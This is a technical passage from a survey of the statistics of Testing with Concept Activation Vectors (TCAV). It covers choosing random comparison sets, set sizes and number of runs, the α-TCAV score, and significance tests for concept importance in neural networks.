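A random comparison set may happen to contain the concept. If a share $c$ of the comparison population shows it, and those examples resemble the concept set, then the comparison mean is $(1-c)\,m_0 + c\,m_C$, where $m_0$ is the mean of the examples without the concept. The expected CAV becomes

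$$m_C - m_N = (1-c)(m_C - m_0)$$

Stray examples of the concept in the comparison set shorten the CAV but don't change its expected direction. With Pascal's images as the comparison population, a "dog" CAV would be 12% shorter on average. The TCAV score doesn't depend on the CAV's length, so the only drawback is that sampling noise becomes slightly larger relative to the CAV. For a rare concept, an analyst can safely leave the stray examples in.

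If a concept is so common that half of the comparison images contain it, the CAV loses half its length. The classifier's test accuracy also becomes harder to interpret, because even a perfect detector of the concept would be marked wrong on those images. With equal numbers of concept and comparison images in the test, that detector's accuracy would be $1 - c/2$, or 75% when $c$ is a half. This may partly explain why the medical classifiers of Nicolson and colleagues did better against "absent" images than against random ones. It can't fully explain their results, since their accuracy was at most 75% even with the "absent" images.

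Where a dataset has labels, it is easy to exclude examples of the concept from the comparison set. *Probing the Probes* (2025) studies 148 object concepts, such as buildings, dogs and cars, in an image classifier. For each concept, it uses 50 images that contain the object and 50 that don't. Both sets come from the same collection, so their source isn't a confounder, but other confounders remain. For example, images without cars also contain fewer roads.

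Without reliable labels, the analyst has to check the images. *From Activation to Specificity* (2026), a study of how the human brain responds to pictures, pairs each target concept with several negative concepts proposed by a language model. For each negative concept, the image-text matching model CLIP retrieves the 100 best-matching images and reranks them to favour those least like the target. A second model then checks that each image shows the negative concept and not the target.

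The final check would also suit a TCAV comparison set, but the second ranking is riskier. The pictures least like "racket" probably include few tennis courts or other sports grounds, so selecting them would recreate the indoor comparison set from the example above. Removing images that contain the concept is safer than selecting the images furthest from it.

### Leaving out the class

The tested class raises a similar problem. Let $\pi$ be the share of all images that belong to the class, with mean activation $m_k$, and let $m_{\text{other}}$ be the mean of the remaining images. If the analyst removes the class from the comparison set, the CAV of every concept gains the term

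$$m_{\text{all}} - m_{\text{other}} = \pi\,(m_k - m_{\text{other}})$$

which points towards the class, and a step in that direction will usually raise the class logit. In a network with 1,000 equally common classes, the term is negligible. In a network with two equally common classes, it is half the difference between them. A themeless mixture of both classes would then get a CAV that points straight from the other class to the tested one. It could easily receive a high score, although it has no theme at all.

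The random concepts may not reveal this. If the analyst removes the class from both sides of each random pair, both sets still come from one population, so by the symmetry argument their scores stay centred on 0.5. The real concept, which leans towards the class, is then compared with a null distribution that doesn't. If the analyst removes the class only from the random concepts, the baseline is tilted as in the earlier zebra example, and its average score is usually below 0.5.

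| Where the analyst keeps or removes the class | Average score of random concepts | Effect on the real concept's CAV |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it in all sets | 0.5 | None |
| Removes it from random concepts and comparison sets | 0.5 | Leans towards the class |
| Removes it from random concepts only | Usually below 0.5 | None |

Keeping images of the class in all sets suits the most common question, which is whether the concept influences the class more consistently than an arbitrary set of the network's usual inputs would. However, some random concepts then contain more class images than their comparison sets and so score high, which widens the null distribution and makes the test more conservative.

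Excluding examples of the class from the random concepts makes sense only if the analyst wants to know how examples from outside the class that share no theme affect it. The neutral value for such random concepts, including those drawn from unrelated video classes, is their measured average.

If the class is removed from both kinds of set, the CAV contrasts the class with its rivals. *Scale-Preserving Automatic Concept Extraction (SPACE)*, which finds concepts automatically by cutting patches out of a class's images, takes its random patches from all classes except the one under study. One of its test datasets has only two classes, cracked and intact concrete. The patches under test all come from cracked concrete and the random patches from intact concrete, so the CAV would also pick up any other difference between the two classes, such as lighting. A better null for this design would be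 sets of arbitrary patches from the cracked images, each contrasted with the same intact patches, because these random concepts would be biased towards the class just as the real ones are.

Removing the individual images that the analyst scores from the comparison set is a separate precaution and is always sensible. If a test image with activations $a$ and gradient $g$ is also one of $n$ comparison images, the CAV includes the term $-a/n$, and the image's sensitivity includes $-g \cdot a/n$. The product $g \cdot a$ is often positive for images of the class, because their activations produce a high logit. When it is positive, the overlap lowers the sensitivities slightly but systematically.

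Captum's *Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) on Imagenet Dataset and GoogleNet model* takes this precaution. The tutorial tests "striped" on 50 zebra photographs and instructs users to draw four sets of 120 random images uniformly from ImageNet, whose standard version has 1,000 classes of photographs. The random images should be distinct from the concept images and the zebra images. It is unclear whether this excludes all zebras or just the 50 under test, but the difference is small here because, if the classes are equally common, only about 11% of random sets this size would contain a zebra.

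### Matching the format

Two sets can differ in ways that have nothing to do with their subject, such as resolution, cropping, padding or the camera. Suppose the concept examples come from source $A$ and the comparison examples from source $B$. If $m_A$ and $m_B$ are the mean activations of ordinary examples from the two sources, then

$$m_C - m_B = (m_C - m_A) + (m_A - m_B)$$

The first term on the right is what distinguishes the concept within its own source, and the second is the difference between the sources. Random concepts drawn entirely from $B$ lack the second term, so a concept can beat all of them because its examples have a different file format.

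To check for this, the analyst can take examples from $A$ that share no theme and test them against the same comparison sets from $B$. If these also beat the usual random concepts, the format alone is enough to produce a significant score. The analyst could use them as the null distribution instead, but if the sources differ greatly, both they and the real concept may score too close to 1 to tell apart. It is better to take the concept set, the comparison sets and the random concepts from one source and process them all the same way.

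Captum's zebra tutorial takes its 120 striped images from a collection of textures, in which a pattern typically fills the picture, and its random images from ImageNet, whose photographs mostly show objects in their surroundings. "Striped" scores between 0.98 and 1 against two random sets in all three layers, and the difference between textures and scenes could account for some of that. But the tutorial also compares "striped" with "zigzagged" and "dotted", which come from the same texture collection, and "striped" again scores very high in every layer, so the difference in source can't explain the whole result.

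The mismatch is plainer in a second Captum tutorial, which tests the concept "positive adjectives" on a network that classifies the sentiment of film reviews. Each concept example is a word or short phrase, such as "so good", among full stops and padding. The random examples are pieces of lines from poems. Both have exactly seven tokens (words or punctuation marks) because the network needs inputs of that length. But a classifier could separate the two sets perfectly by counting full stops, without using the meaning of any word. Neutral words among the same full stops would make a fairer comparison.

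Methods that cut patches out of images have to deal with format. ACE, the earlier method on which *SPACE* builds, cuts irregular segments out of the class images, pads them with a plain colour and enlarges them to full size. According to *SPACE*, ACE then compares these segments with whole random photographs, so its test may measure the importance of the padding and resizing instead of the concept. *SPACE* cuts square patches and tiles each one to fill an image, which keeps details at their original size. It treats the random patches the same way.

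On the concrete images, with one of the networks, the two methods gave very different results. *SPACE* found one concept in each run, cracks, and gave it a score of 1. ACE gave 48% of its concepts a score of 0 and none a score above 0.61. Most of the concepts that did show cracks scored close to 0, as if cracks counted against the class "cracked". This suggests that the format can affect the score more than the concept does, but it doesn't show how much of the difference came from the random sets, since the methods also differ in how they cut, select and group the patches. *SPACE* also doesn't fully match its random patches to its concept patches, because it keeps only the concept patches that a saliency map ranks as most important for the class and doesn't filter the random ones this way.

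*ConEx* gets a close match more cheaply. Its positive and negative examples are both masked regions of images, so the masking can't distinguish them.

Position in the frame is part of the format too. Nicolson and colleagues built CAVs for stripes from pictures in which the stripes were always on the left or always on the right, and tested them on a network with the class "striped triangles on the left". The CAVs for stripes on the left scored high, while those for stripes on the right often didn't differ significantly from the random CAVs. An analyst whose pictures happened to show stripes on only one side would have taken one of these results for the effect of stripes in general. Flipping images at random is a partial remedy. When Nicolson and colleagues did this for image artefacts such as dark borders in the melanoma data, the classifiers became more accurate and the concepts were significant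 in more layers.

For recordings of brain activity, it is easy to match the length and processing of the concept examples, but harder to match their source. *Concept-based explainability for an EEG transformer model* tests concepts on networks that detect seizures or tell which fist a person moves. It uses 50 random concepts with at most 40 examples each. These examples are 4- or 60-second windows, the same lengths as the concept examples. They come from recordings of people at rest and from unannotated stretches of a dataset on recording artefacts, all made at one hospital. The examples of fist movements come from a different dataset, so a "left fist" CAV may partly capture the difference in source.

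The study's results suggest that this isn't the main effect. For the class "left fist movement", the concept "left fist" had a significant positive influence and "right fist" a significant negative one, although both come from the same dataset. A difference in source would have pushed both scores in the same direction. The concepts for activity in particular brain areas are even less likely to be affected by such a difference, because they come from the same resting recordings as many of the random windows. Activity in the motor areas of the right hemisphere, which controls the left hand, scored significantly above 0.5 in all five layers.

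The result for eye movements is harder to interpret. Eye movements counted against the class "left fist movement", which the study attributes to the noise that such artefacts add to a recording. But the random windows were unusually clean. Some came from resting recordings, where the selection criteria, including a limit on extreme values, had removed about 90% of the candidates. The others came from stretches without annotated artefacts. The "eye movement" CAV may therefore represent little more than "disturbed recording". A comparison with random windows that contain other kinds of artefact would show whether eye movements have an effect of their own.

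## How many random sets are needed, and how large should each be?

After deciding where the random examples come from, the analyst chooses the number of examples in each run, $N$, and the number of runs, $s$. If no example appears in two runs, the total number of random examples needed is $R = sN$. For instance, 2,000 photographs are enough for one run of 2,000 or 40 runs of 50.

Practice varies. Kim and colleagues typically use 500 runs, Nicolson and colleagues use 30 random sets, and Captum's zebra tutorial compares "striped" with only two random sets. Two papers from 2026 calculate the effects of the number of runs and the size of each random set, $N$. Wenkmann and Garreau recommend several runs with a modest $N$ for a stable TCAV score, while Schnoor and colleagues recommend using the whole budget for one CAV and changing the score.

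### Larger sets make the CAV steadier

Wenkmann and Garreau measure the variability of a CAV by adding up the variances of its components. When the CAV is a difference of means and the concept set is fixed, only the comparison set's term remains in the earlier covariance formula, so the variance falls as $1/N$. They prove that the same rate holds for logistic regression and support vector machines as $N$ grows, under some technical conditions. An input's sensitivity is a dot product with the CAV, so its variance also falls as $1/N$.

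They then tested the rate on image classifiers, a small network that predicts income from a table of personal data, language models applied to film reviews, and models that combine images with text. They varied $N$ from 10 to 300. For each value, they learned 50 CAVs from fresh random draws, measured how much the 50 differed, and repeated the procedure 10 times. They concluded that the variance falls roughly as $1/N$ for every type of data.

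In the fitted curves, the variance follows $1/N$ much more closely for some ways of learning a CAV than for others. Each curve has the form $a/N + b$, where $b$ would be zero if the variance fell exactly as $1/N$. The table gives the curves for layer2 of ResNet-50, an image classifier.

| How the CAV is learned | Fitted variance of the CAV | At $N=10$ | At $N=300$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $7.24/N + 0.011$ | 0.73 | 0.03 |
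| Logistic regression | $7.71/N + 0.100$ | 0.87 | 0.13 |
| Support vector machine | $3.01/N + 0.488$ | 0.79 | 0.50 |

With 30 times as many random images, the variance falls by a factor of 21 for the difference of means, 7 for logistic regression and only 1.6 for the support vector machine. The support vector machine is the original software's default, so an analyst who keeps it may gain little from larger sets. One possible reason is that the software fits this classifier with a randomised procedure, whose noise may not shrink as $N$ grows.

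### Why the score can stay unstable

A steadier CAV doesn't always give a steadier score. Wenkmann and Garreau found that in many settings the variance of the TCAV score fell at first and then levelled off. They attribute the plateau largely to borderline inputs, whose sensitivity to the concept is close to zero. The gradient at such an input is almost at right angles to the CAV, so a slight turn of the CAV can reverse the sign of the sensitivity. Because the score counts only signs, this reversal switches the input between counting fully and not counting at all.

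Schnoor and colleagues model the sensitivity of a single input as a normal variable with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2/N$. Here $\mu$ is the sensitivity the analyst would find with unlimited examples, and $\sigma$ describes how noisy the estimate is. The sensitivity is then positive with probability $\Phi(\sqrt{N}\mu/\sigma)$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable lies below $x$.

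| $\mu/\sigma$ | Chance of a positive sign, $N=10$ | $N=300$ | $N=10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

When $\mu/\sigma$ is 0.01, the sign is still close to random at $N=300$, although it would stabilize at a large enough $N$. Only inputs with $\mu$ exactly zero have a sign that keeps flipping however large $N$ gets. A curve that looks flat between $N=10$ and $N=300$ could therefore have leveled off permanently or still be declining very slowly.

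The inputs of a class all share one CAV, so they often flip together. Averaging over them would remove most of this noise only if they flipped independently. Suppose 20 of 100 zebra pictures are borderline. The standard deviation of the score is 0.022 if they flip independently and 0.1 if they all flip together. In the second case, adding more zebra pictures of the same kind won't reduce it.

When both sets come from one population, the expected CAV is zero, so every input is borderline for a random concept. Larger sets only shorten a random CAV, so when the CAV is computed as a difference of means, the null distribution is nearly as wide with 5,000 examples per set as with 50. Larger sets can still help a real concept stand out, because they reduce the variation in its scores.

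Wenkmann and Garreau also fitted curves to the variance of the TCAV score. The last column below uses those curves to calculate how many runs an analyst would need, with 50 random examples in each, to bring the standard error of the mean score down to 0.02. (The standard error is the standard deviation of the mean over all runs.)

| Network and way of learning the CAV | Fitted variance of the score | Standard deviation at $N=10$ | At $N=300$ | Runs needed at $N=50$ |
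|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (layer2), logistic regression | $0.0396/N + 0.0013$ | 0.07 | 0.04 | 6 |
| Film reviews (BERT, encoder layer 4), logistic regression | $0.329/N + 0.0226$ | 0.24 | 0.15 | 73 |
| Film reviews (BERT, encoder layer 4), difference of means | $0.449/N$ | 0.21 | 0.04 | 23 |
| Income (first hidden layer), support vector machine, concept "female" | $1.53/N + 0.0533$ | 0.45 | 0.24 | 210 |

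These curves don't fully support the paper's summary that the variance of the score is approximately constant in most settings. For ResNet-50, the variance falls by a factor of 3.6 between $N=10$ and $N=300$. For the film reviews, it levels off with logistic regression but not with a difference of means, although the network, layer and concepts are the same.

Borderline inputs may explain only part of that contrast. The two ways of learning a CAV can give different directions, and so different borderline inputs. But with logistic regression, the variance of the CAV itself also levels off in this layer (the fit is $4.27/N + 0.096$), whereas with a difference of means it shows no floor. Some of the instability in the scores therefore probably comes from CAVs that have not converged.

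### How many runs are enough

If the runs are independent and each score has variance $v$, the mean of $s$ scores has variance $v/s$. An analyst who doesn't know $v$ can use 1/4, the largest possible variance of a quantity that always lies between 0 and 1. Schnoor and colleagues apply this bound to TCAV scores. The variance reaches 1/4 only when the score is 0 in half of the runs and 1 in the other half. This can happen with a random concept if all inputs of the class have the same gradient.

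The standard deviation of the mean score is therefore at most $0.5/\sqrt{s}$.

| Independent runs | Largest possible standard deviation of the mean score |
|---|---|
| 10 | 0.158 |
| 30 | 0.091 |
| 500 | 0.022 |

At this ceiling, a mean score of 0.7 is 1.3 standard deviations from 0.5 after 10 runs and almost nine after 500. Most analyses should need fewer runs than the ceiling implies. To estimate how many, the analyst can make 20 trial runs and divide the variance of their scores by the square of the desired standard error. For ResNet-50 in the table above, six runs would be enough, compared with 625 at the ceiling.

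The calculation assumes independent runs, so 500 runs with 50 examples each require 25,000 examples. If the analyst has only 1,000 random images and draws from them repeatedly, every run shares the peculiarities of that collection. When the CAV is a difference of means, 20 runs of 50 already use as many draws as there are images, and more runs can at most halve the variance of the average CAV.

Pairing random sets with one another raises the same problem. Thirty sets form 435 pairs, but each set appears in 29 of them. Suppose all inputs have the same gradient, the CAVs are differences of means, and the analyst scores each pair in one arbitrary order. The mean of the 435 scores then has a standard deviation of 0.064, about the same as that of the mean of 60 independent runs.

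### What splitting the budget does to the score

Wenkmann and Garreau advise analysts who need a stable CAV direction, for example to steer a network's behaviour, to use a difference of means and as large an $N$ as computing resources allow. They advise analysts who need a stable score to split the random examples into several runs and average the results. They tested this second approach on an image classifier by dividing 2,000 random images into a growing number of sets, and the variance of the mean score fell as the number of sets rose. They don't say how large a "modest" $N$ is, and they advise recalibrating the numbers for each new network, layer and implementation.

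Schnoor and colleagues object that splitting a fixed budget also makes every run noisier. In their model, the expected score of a single input is $\Phi(\sqrt{R/s}\,\mu/\sigma)$, which approaches 0.5 as $s$ grows. The next table applies their formulas to a budget of 2,000 random images. The "clear" input has $\mu/\sigma = 0.1$ and the neutral input has $\mu = 0$.

| Runs × images per run | Clear input: expected score | Clear input: standard deviation | Neutral input: expected score | Neutral input: standard deviation |
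|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 × 2,000 | 1.00 | 0.002 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| 10 × 200 | 0.92 | 0.085 | 0.50 | 0.158 |
| 40 × 50 | 0.76 | 0.068 | 0.50 | 0.079 |
| 200 × 10 | 0.62 | 0.034 | 0.50 | 0.035 |

Splitting the budget across several smaller runs makes the neutral input's score vary less. For the clear input, one large run almost always gives the right sign, whereas splitting moves the expected score away from 1 and raises the standard deviation. A score that always equalled 0.5 would have no variance, so low variance alone is not enough. The test with 2,000 images measured only the variance of the mean score, so it could not detect the shift in the expected score.

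The shift does less harm in a comparison with random concepts, whose scores stay centred on 0.5 at every set size. With 10 runs, the clear input's expected score is above 0.5 by 2.7 times the standard deviation of the neutral input's score. This multiple rises to 3.3 with 40 runs and 3.5 with 200. A single run can't separate the two inputs, because the neutral one also scores 1 half the time. But scores from different set sizes are not comparable, because a concept may look weaker in one layer than in another only because the analyst used fewer images there.

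Counting signs also wastes information. With the pooled CAV from all 2,000 images, the clear input's sensitivity is 4.5 standard deviations above zero, farther than with any of the splits.

### α-TCAV replaces the sign with a smooth function

The method α-TCAV, which Schnoor and colleagues propose, uses this information. The analyst learns one CAV from the whole budget and computes the sensitivity $S_i$ of each of the $m$ inputs. The analyst also estimates $\tau_i$, the standard deviation that $S_i$ would have if the examples were drawn afresh. The score is

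$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Phi\!\left(\kappa\,\frac{S_i}{\tau_i}\right)$$

where $\kappa$ sets how sharply the function rises from 0 to 1. With $\kappa = 1$, an input whose sensitivity is three standard deviations above zero contributes 0.999, and one whose sensitivity is 0.2 standard deviations above zero contributes 0.58. Both contribute 1 to the standard TCAV score, which is the limit of α-TCAV for very large $\kappa$.

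For a difference of means, $\tau_i$ is easy to estimate. The analyst takes the dot product of the input's gradient with each example's activations, computes the variance of these products within each set, divides each variance by the size of its set, and adds the two results. The square root of the sum is the estimate of $\tau_i$.

Schnoor and colleagues single out two values of $\kappa$. With $\kappa = 1$, each input contributes to the score the probability that its underlying sensitivity $\mu$ is positive, if all values of $\mu$ were equally plausible beforehand. With $\kappa = 1/\sqrt{s-1}$, the score has the same expected value as the mean of $s$ separate runs.

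Each kind of score follows a known distribution for a single input. A single sign is 1 or 0, so it follows a Bernoulli distribution. The mean of $s$ runs follows a binomial distribution divided by $s$. An α-TCAV score follows a probit-normal distribution, which is the distribution of $\Phi$ applied to a normal variable. The variances below are for a neutral input and $s = 5$.

| Score | Distribution | Possible values | Variance for a neutral input |
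|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, one CAV | Bernoulli | 0 or 1 | 0.250 |
| Mean of 5 runs | Binomial, divided by 5 | 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 1 | 0.050 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 0.5$ (matches 5 runs) | Probit-normal | Anything between 0 and 1 | 0.032 |
| α-TCAV, $\kappa = 1$ | Probit-normal | Anything between 0 and 1 | 0.083 |

For a neutral input, the matched version has about a third less variance than the mean of separate runs. Schnoor and colleagues prove that its variance is never larger than the mean's, even for the score of a whole class whose inputs share one CAV. The proof assumes that CAVs are normally distributed and that the analyst knows their covariance, so the guarantee may not hold exactly when the covariance is estimated.

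With either recommended version, more data still doesn't steady the score of a neutral concept. As the budget grows, $S_i$ and $\tau_i$ shrink together, so the standard deviation of their ratio stays at 1. With $\kappa = 1$, a neutral input is equally likely to receive any value between 0 and 1, however many examples the analyst uses. The variance of this value is 0.083, which is well below that of a single sign but above that of the mean of five runs. An α-TCAV score for a real concept therefore still needs a comparison with random concepts.

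### The test on bird photographs

Schnoor and colleagues tested their method, α-TCAV, on CUB-200-2011, a dataset of bird photographs labelled with species and attributes. They trained a small classifier three times, with different random seeds, on top of a fixed image network, ResNet-18. They scored ten attributes for ten species with budgets of 40, 160 and 400 examples, counting concept and comparison examples together. In every setting, they redrew the examples 250 times and compared α-TCAV with the standard score and with the mean of five runs.

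The version with $\kappa = 0.5$ closely matched the expected score from five runs and had the lowest variance of all the methods, while the standard score from one CAV had the highest. Each version of α-TCAV ranked the concepts almost exactly as its counterpart did, so an analyst who only wants to know which of several clearly different attributes matters most would gain little from switching.

The variance of the CAVs fell roughly as $1/N$. The variance of the class scores fell more slowly, but it fell for every method, including the standard one. It therefore does not have to level off, at least for these attributes and budgets.

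Schnoor and colleagues judged the scores' accuracy by comparing them with the signs of sensitivities to CAVs learned from a larger reference set. Their pooled reference CAVs contrast all birds that have an attribute with all birds that lack it. Because attributes are more common in some species than in others, this contrast also partly separates species. Their balanced reference CAVs make the same contrast within each species and then average the results.

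The version with $\kappa = 1$ did particularly well against the pooled reference, while $\kappa = 0.5$ was more reliable against the balanced one. For some smooth scores, the error against the balanced reference rose slightly as the budget grew. Schnoor and colleagues attribute this to lower noise, which makes the systematic difference between the two directions easier to see. A larger budget gives a more precise CAV for the chosen comparison, but it can't correct a poor choice of comparison examples.

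### Whether to split or pool

The two papers agree that the variance of a CAV falls as $1/N$, that the sign function makes the score unstable near zero, and that averaging over runs steadies the score of a neutral concept. They differ on the remedy because they judge it by different criteria. Wenkmann and Garreau keep the standard score and try to reduce its variance. Schnoor and colleagues also consider how far the expected score is from the score that noise-free data would give, and small sets do worse on that criterion.

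A random baseline needs many random concepts to show how widely their scores vary. Pooling 25,000 images into a single random concept gives only one draw from the null distribution, and its score may be 0.1 or 0.9. The number of concepts needed also depends on the significance test.

The advice to pool is more useful for choosing $N$. The analyst can increase $N$ until the real concept's mean score stops moving away from 0.5, then choose $s$ from the variance of a few trial runs. If the random concepts use the same $N$, any effect of set size on the fitted classifier applies to both the real and random concepts.

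### Uncertainty from the concept set

Redrawing the random examples does not show how much the score depends on the concept examples. For a difference of means, the variance of the CAV has one part from each set. If both populations have the same covariance and the concept set contains 30 pictures, the total variance is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{30} + \frac{1}{N}$$

This is 0.067 for $N = 30$ and 0.037 for $N = 300$, and it never falls below 0.033. Schnoor and colleagues derive such a floor for any fixed number of concept examples. Wenkmann and Garreau leave it out of their main analysis because they treat the concept set as fixed.

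Repeated runs with the same 30 pictures show only the $1/N$ part of the variance, which is one-eleventh of the total at $N = 300$. After 500 runs, the standard error may be 0.022 or less, but it applies only to the average score for those 30 pictures. Another 30 pictures of stripes could have a clearly different average.

To include this uncertainty, the analyst can resample the concept pictures with replacement for every run, or collect a second concept set and compare the results. Using more concept examples also helps. In Wenkmann and Garreau's experiments, larger concept sets generally gave steadier CAVs and sensitivities for images, tables, text and multimodal data, though the TCAV scores improved less regularly. They warn that a larger set can still represent the concept badly. Resampling the same pictures would not reveal this problem.

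## Which statistical test should compare a concept with its random baseline?

A significance test converts scores into a p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. The analyst rejects the null when the p-value falls below a threshold, often 0.05. The tests used for TCAV have different formulas, but the choice of what to count as one observation matters more. An observation can be a run, a whole concept set or a single example, and a test that uses the wrong unit can give a significant result almost every time.

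### The t-test against 0.5

Kim and colleagues count runs. They apply a two-sided t-test to the scores of their runs (typically 500), all of which use the same concept set. If $\bar T$ is the mean score of $s$ runs and $d$ is their standard deviation, the statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar T - 0.5}{d/\sqrt{s}}$$

The denominator is the standard error, and a large positive or negative $t$ gives a small p-value. The test assumes that the runs are independent and that their mean score is roughly normally distributed. Kim and colleagues reason that a meaningful concept should score consistently from run to run.

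Suppose a concept has a mean score of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.1.

| Runs | Standard error | $t$ | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.032 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 500 | 0.0045 | 4.47 | 0.00001 |

The two rows have the same concept, network and mean score, and differ only in the number of runs. The result becomes significant at about 100 runs. This would be unremarkable in most sciences, where more data should reveal smaller differences, but extra runs take only computing time and add no new examples of the concept.

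### Why more runs don't add evidence about the concept

An arbitrary concept set can pass this test, as the earlier example of 50 fixed photographs showed. Repeated runs give a more precise average score for that one set but little information about how other sets would score.

We can calculate how often the t-test passes an arbitrary concept set in the extreme case where all inputs of the class share one gradient and the CAV is a difference of means. If all the sets have the same size and come from one population, the arbitrary set's mean is equally likely to take any rank along the gradient among the $s+1$ sets. The set scores 1 against every comparison set that ranks below it and 0 against the others, so the number of runs in which it scores 1 is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to $s$. With ten runs, the t-test rejects at 0.05 when that number is 0, 1, 9 or 10, which is four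 of the 11 possibilities. (When all runs agree, the standard deviation is zero, and the table counts this as a rejection.)

| Runs | False positives, same arbitrary concept set in every run | False positives, new arbitrary concept set in every run |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36% | 2% |
| 30 | 65% | 4% |
| 500 | 91% | 5% |

The test's error rate should be 5%. Halving the threshold, as Kim and colleagues do, only lowers the 91% to 90%. Real gradients differ between inputs, so the typical error rate is probably lower than the middle column shows, but it still rises with the number of runs.

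The last column shows that the t-test is sound when the runs are independent. An analyst with 300 pictures of stripes could split them into ten groups of 30 and use each group once. Schnoor and colleagues define the average over several runs this way, with separate concept examples and separate comparison examples for each run. Few analysts have enough pictures to do this, however. According to Wenkmann and Garreau, concepts in Broden, a widely used collection, have about 50 examples on average.

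### Welch's test against random CAVs

The evaluation catalogue of DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, describes comparing average scores of real and random concepts as the typical significance test for concept explanations. Nicolson and colleagues do this with Welch's t-test:

$$t = \frac{\bar T_C - \bar T_R}{\sqrt{d_C^2/n_C + d_R^2/n_R}}$$

$\bar T_C$, $d_C$ and $n_C$ are the mean, standard deviation and number of the concept's scores, and $\bar T_R$, $d_R$ and $n_R$ are the same quantities for the random CAVs. Welch's t-test, unlike the older two-sample t-test, allows the two groups to have different variances. This suits TCAV because random CAVs usually vary much more than a real concept's CAVs. Nicolson and colleagues learn 30 CAVs per concept and require a p-value below 0.01.

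Measuring the random mean is safer than assuming it is 0.5, because a mismatch between populations can shift it. But the concept's 30 runs still share one concept set. In the extreme case above, about half of all arbitrary sets would pass the test even at the threshold of 0.01.

If Nicolson and colleagues use all 435 pairs of their 30 random sets, the random scores are also dependent, because many pairs share a set. Welch's formula treats the 435 scores as independent and gives their mean a standard error of at most 0.024, whereas the earlier calculation for overlapping pairs gave 0.064. Using each set in only one pair leaves 15 random CAVs, but they are independent.

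Welch's test also compares averages, which can differ clearly even when the scores overlap. Suppose a concept's 500 scores have a mean of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.1, and the scores of 500 independent random CAVs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The test statistic is 7.3, far beyond any usual threshold, even though 40% of the random CAVs score above the concept's mean.

### Counting concept sets

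To learn whether a concept stands out from arbitrary sets, the analyst can treat each random concept exactly like the real one. Every random concept keeps its examples through all the runs, faces the same comparison sets, and ends up with one average score. If $b$ of $K$ random concepts score at least as high as the real concept, the one-sided p-value is

$$p = \frac{b+1}{K+1}$$

The added 1 counts the real concept. Under the null hypothesis, the concept is just another random set, so it is equally likely to take any rank among the $K+1$ sets.

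With 10 random concepts, the smallest possible p-value is 1/11, or about 0.09, so a concept that beats all 10 still isn't significant at 0.05, no matter how many runs are averaged for each concept. The analyst needs at least 19 random concepts to reach a p-value of 0.05 and 99 to reach 0.01. These figures assume that the analyst predicted the direction of the effect in advance. Otherwise, the analyst usually doubles the smaller of the two one-sided p-values, which raises the minimum with 10 random concepts to about 0.18.

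Ties count against the concept. If the concept and three of the ten random concepts all score exactly 1, the concept's one-sided p-value is 4/11, or 0.36.

A t-test can get below these minimums by assuming that the random concepts' averages follow a normal distribution. If $c$ is the real concept's average, and $\bar r$ and $d_r$ are the mean and standard deviation of the random averages, then

$$t = \frac{c-\bar r}{d_r\sqrt{1+1/K}}$$

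For $c = 0.9$, $\bar r = 0.5$, $d_r = 0.15$ and $K = 10$, this gives $t = 2.54$ and a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. The gain depends entirely on assuming that the scores are normally distributed, which is doubtful because they often pile up near 0 and 1. With a standard deviation of 0.42, as in the earlier brightness example, even a perfect score would be only 1.2 standard deviations from the mean.

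### Counting examples

If the CAV is a difference of means, an analyst who can't collect many random concepts can instead use the ratio that α-TCAV computes for each input, which is the input's sensitivity divided by the estimated standard deviation. This ratio is then Welch's statistic again, this time with single examples as the observations. It compares the products $g \cdot a$ for the concept examples with those for the comparison examples, where $g$ is the input's gradient and $a$ is an example's activations.

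This version of the test accounts for the uncertainty from having only 30 or 50 concept pictures, so an arbitrary set of pictures passes about 5% of the time at a threshold of 0.05. It covers one input at a time. Replacing $g$ with the average gradient of the class extends it to the whole class, but it then tests the average sensitivity rather than the share of inputs with positive sensitivity.

### The permutation test and its negative controls

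Pfau and colleagues shuffle the concept labels up to 500 times and stop as soon as the outcome is certain. For example, if the threshold after correction for multiple tests is 0.01, they stop at the sixth shuffled score that is at least as far from neutral as the concept's, because the concept can no longer be significant. Their p-value is the share of shuffled scores at least that far from neutral. They don't add 1 to the count and to the number of shuffles, so the p-value can be exactly zero, which stays significant after any correction. Adding 1 would make the minimum about 0.002 for 500 shuffles.

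A permutation test doesn't need normally distributed scores. As *General Synthetic-Powered Inference* (2025) notes, it is guaranteed to keep the false-positive rate at the chosen level when the two groups have the same distribution. For a CAV, that would mean the concept examples and the comparison examples come from one population. Pictures of stripes and pictures of dots come from different populations, even if the network uses neither to recognise sharks. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover a coherent but irrelevant concept, and only experiments can show how the test behaves for such a concept.

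Pfau and colleagues ran such experiments on GoogLeNet, using colours for the class "apron" and textures for "great white shark". They compared TCAV and its t-test with their own method, RCAV, which takes a finite step along the CAV. The table gives the share of tests that found a significant effect, before and after a Bonferroni correction.

| Negative control | RCAV with permutation test, before | After | TCAV with t-test, before | After |
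|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour for apron | 5% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Texture for shark | 13% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

These percentages probably come from few tests. Pfau and colleagues tested five layers and name four colours and three textures, which would make 20 tests for the apron and 15 for the shark. The 5% would then be one test and the 13% two. Even if the 15 tests were independent, finding no errors in 15 tests would be compatible with a true error rate of up to 18%.

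The comparison in the table also changes both the score and the test. Pfau and colleagues separated the effects of the two for the shark, using uncorrected p-values. Their third test compares the concept with random vectors of length 1.

| Test | RCAV's score | TCAV's score |
|---|---|---|
| Permutation test | 13% | 60% |
| Random vectors | 40% | 80% |
| t-test | 93% | 100% |

The test makes the larger difference, but an analyst who keeps the TCAV score and only switches to shuffled labels would still get 60%. This may be because RCAV measures the probability the network assigns to a class, whereas TCAV uses the logit. A change that raises every class's logit equally counts as positive in TCAV but leaves the probabilities unchanged.

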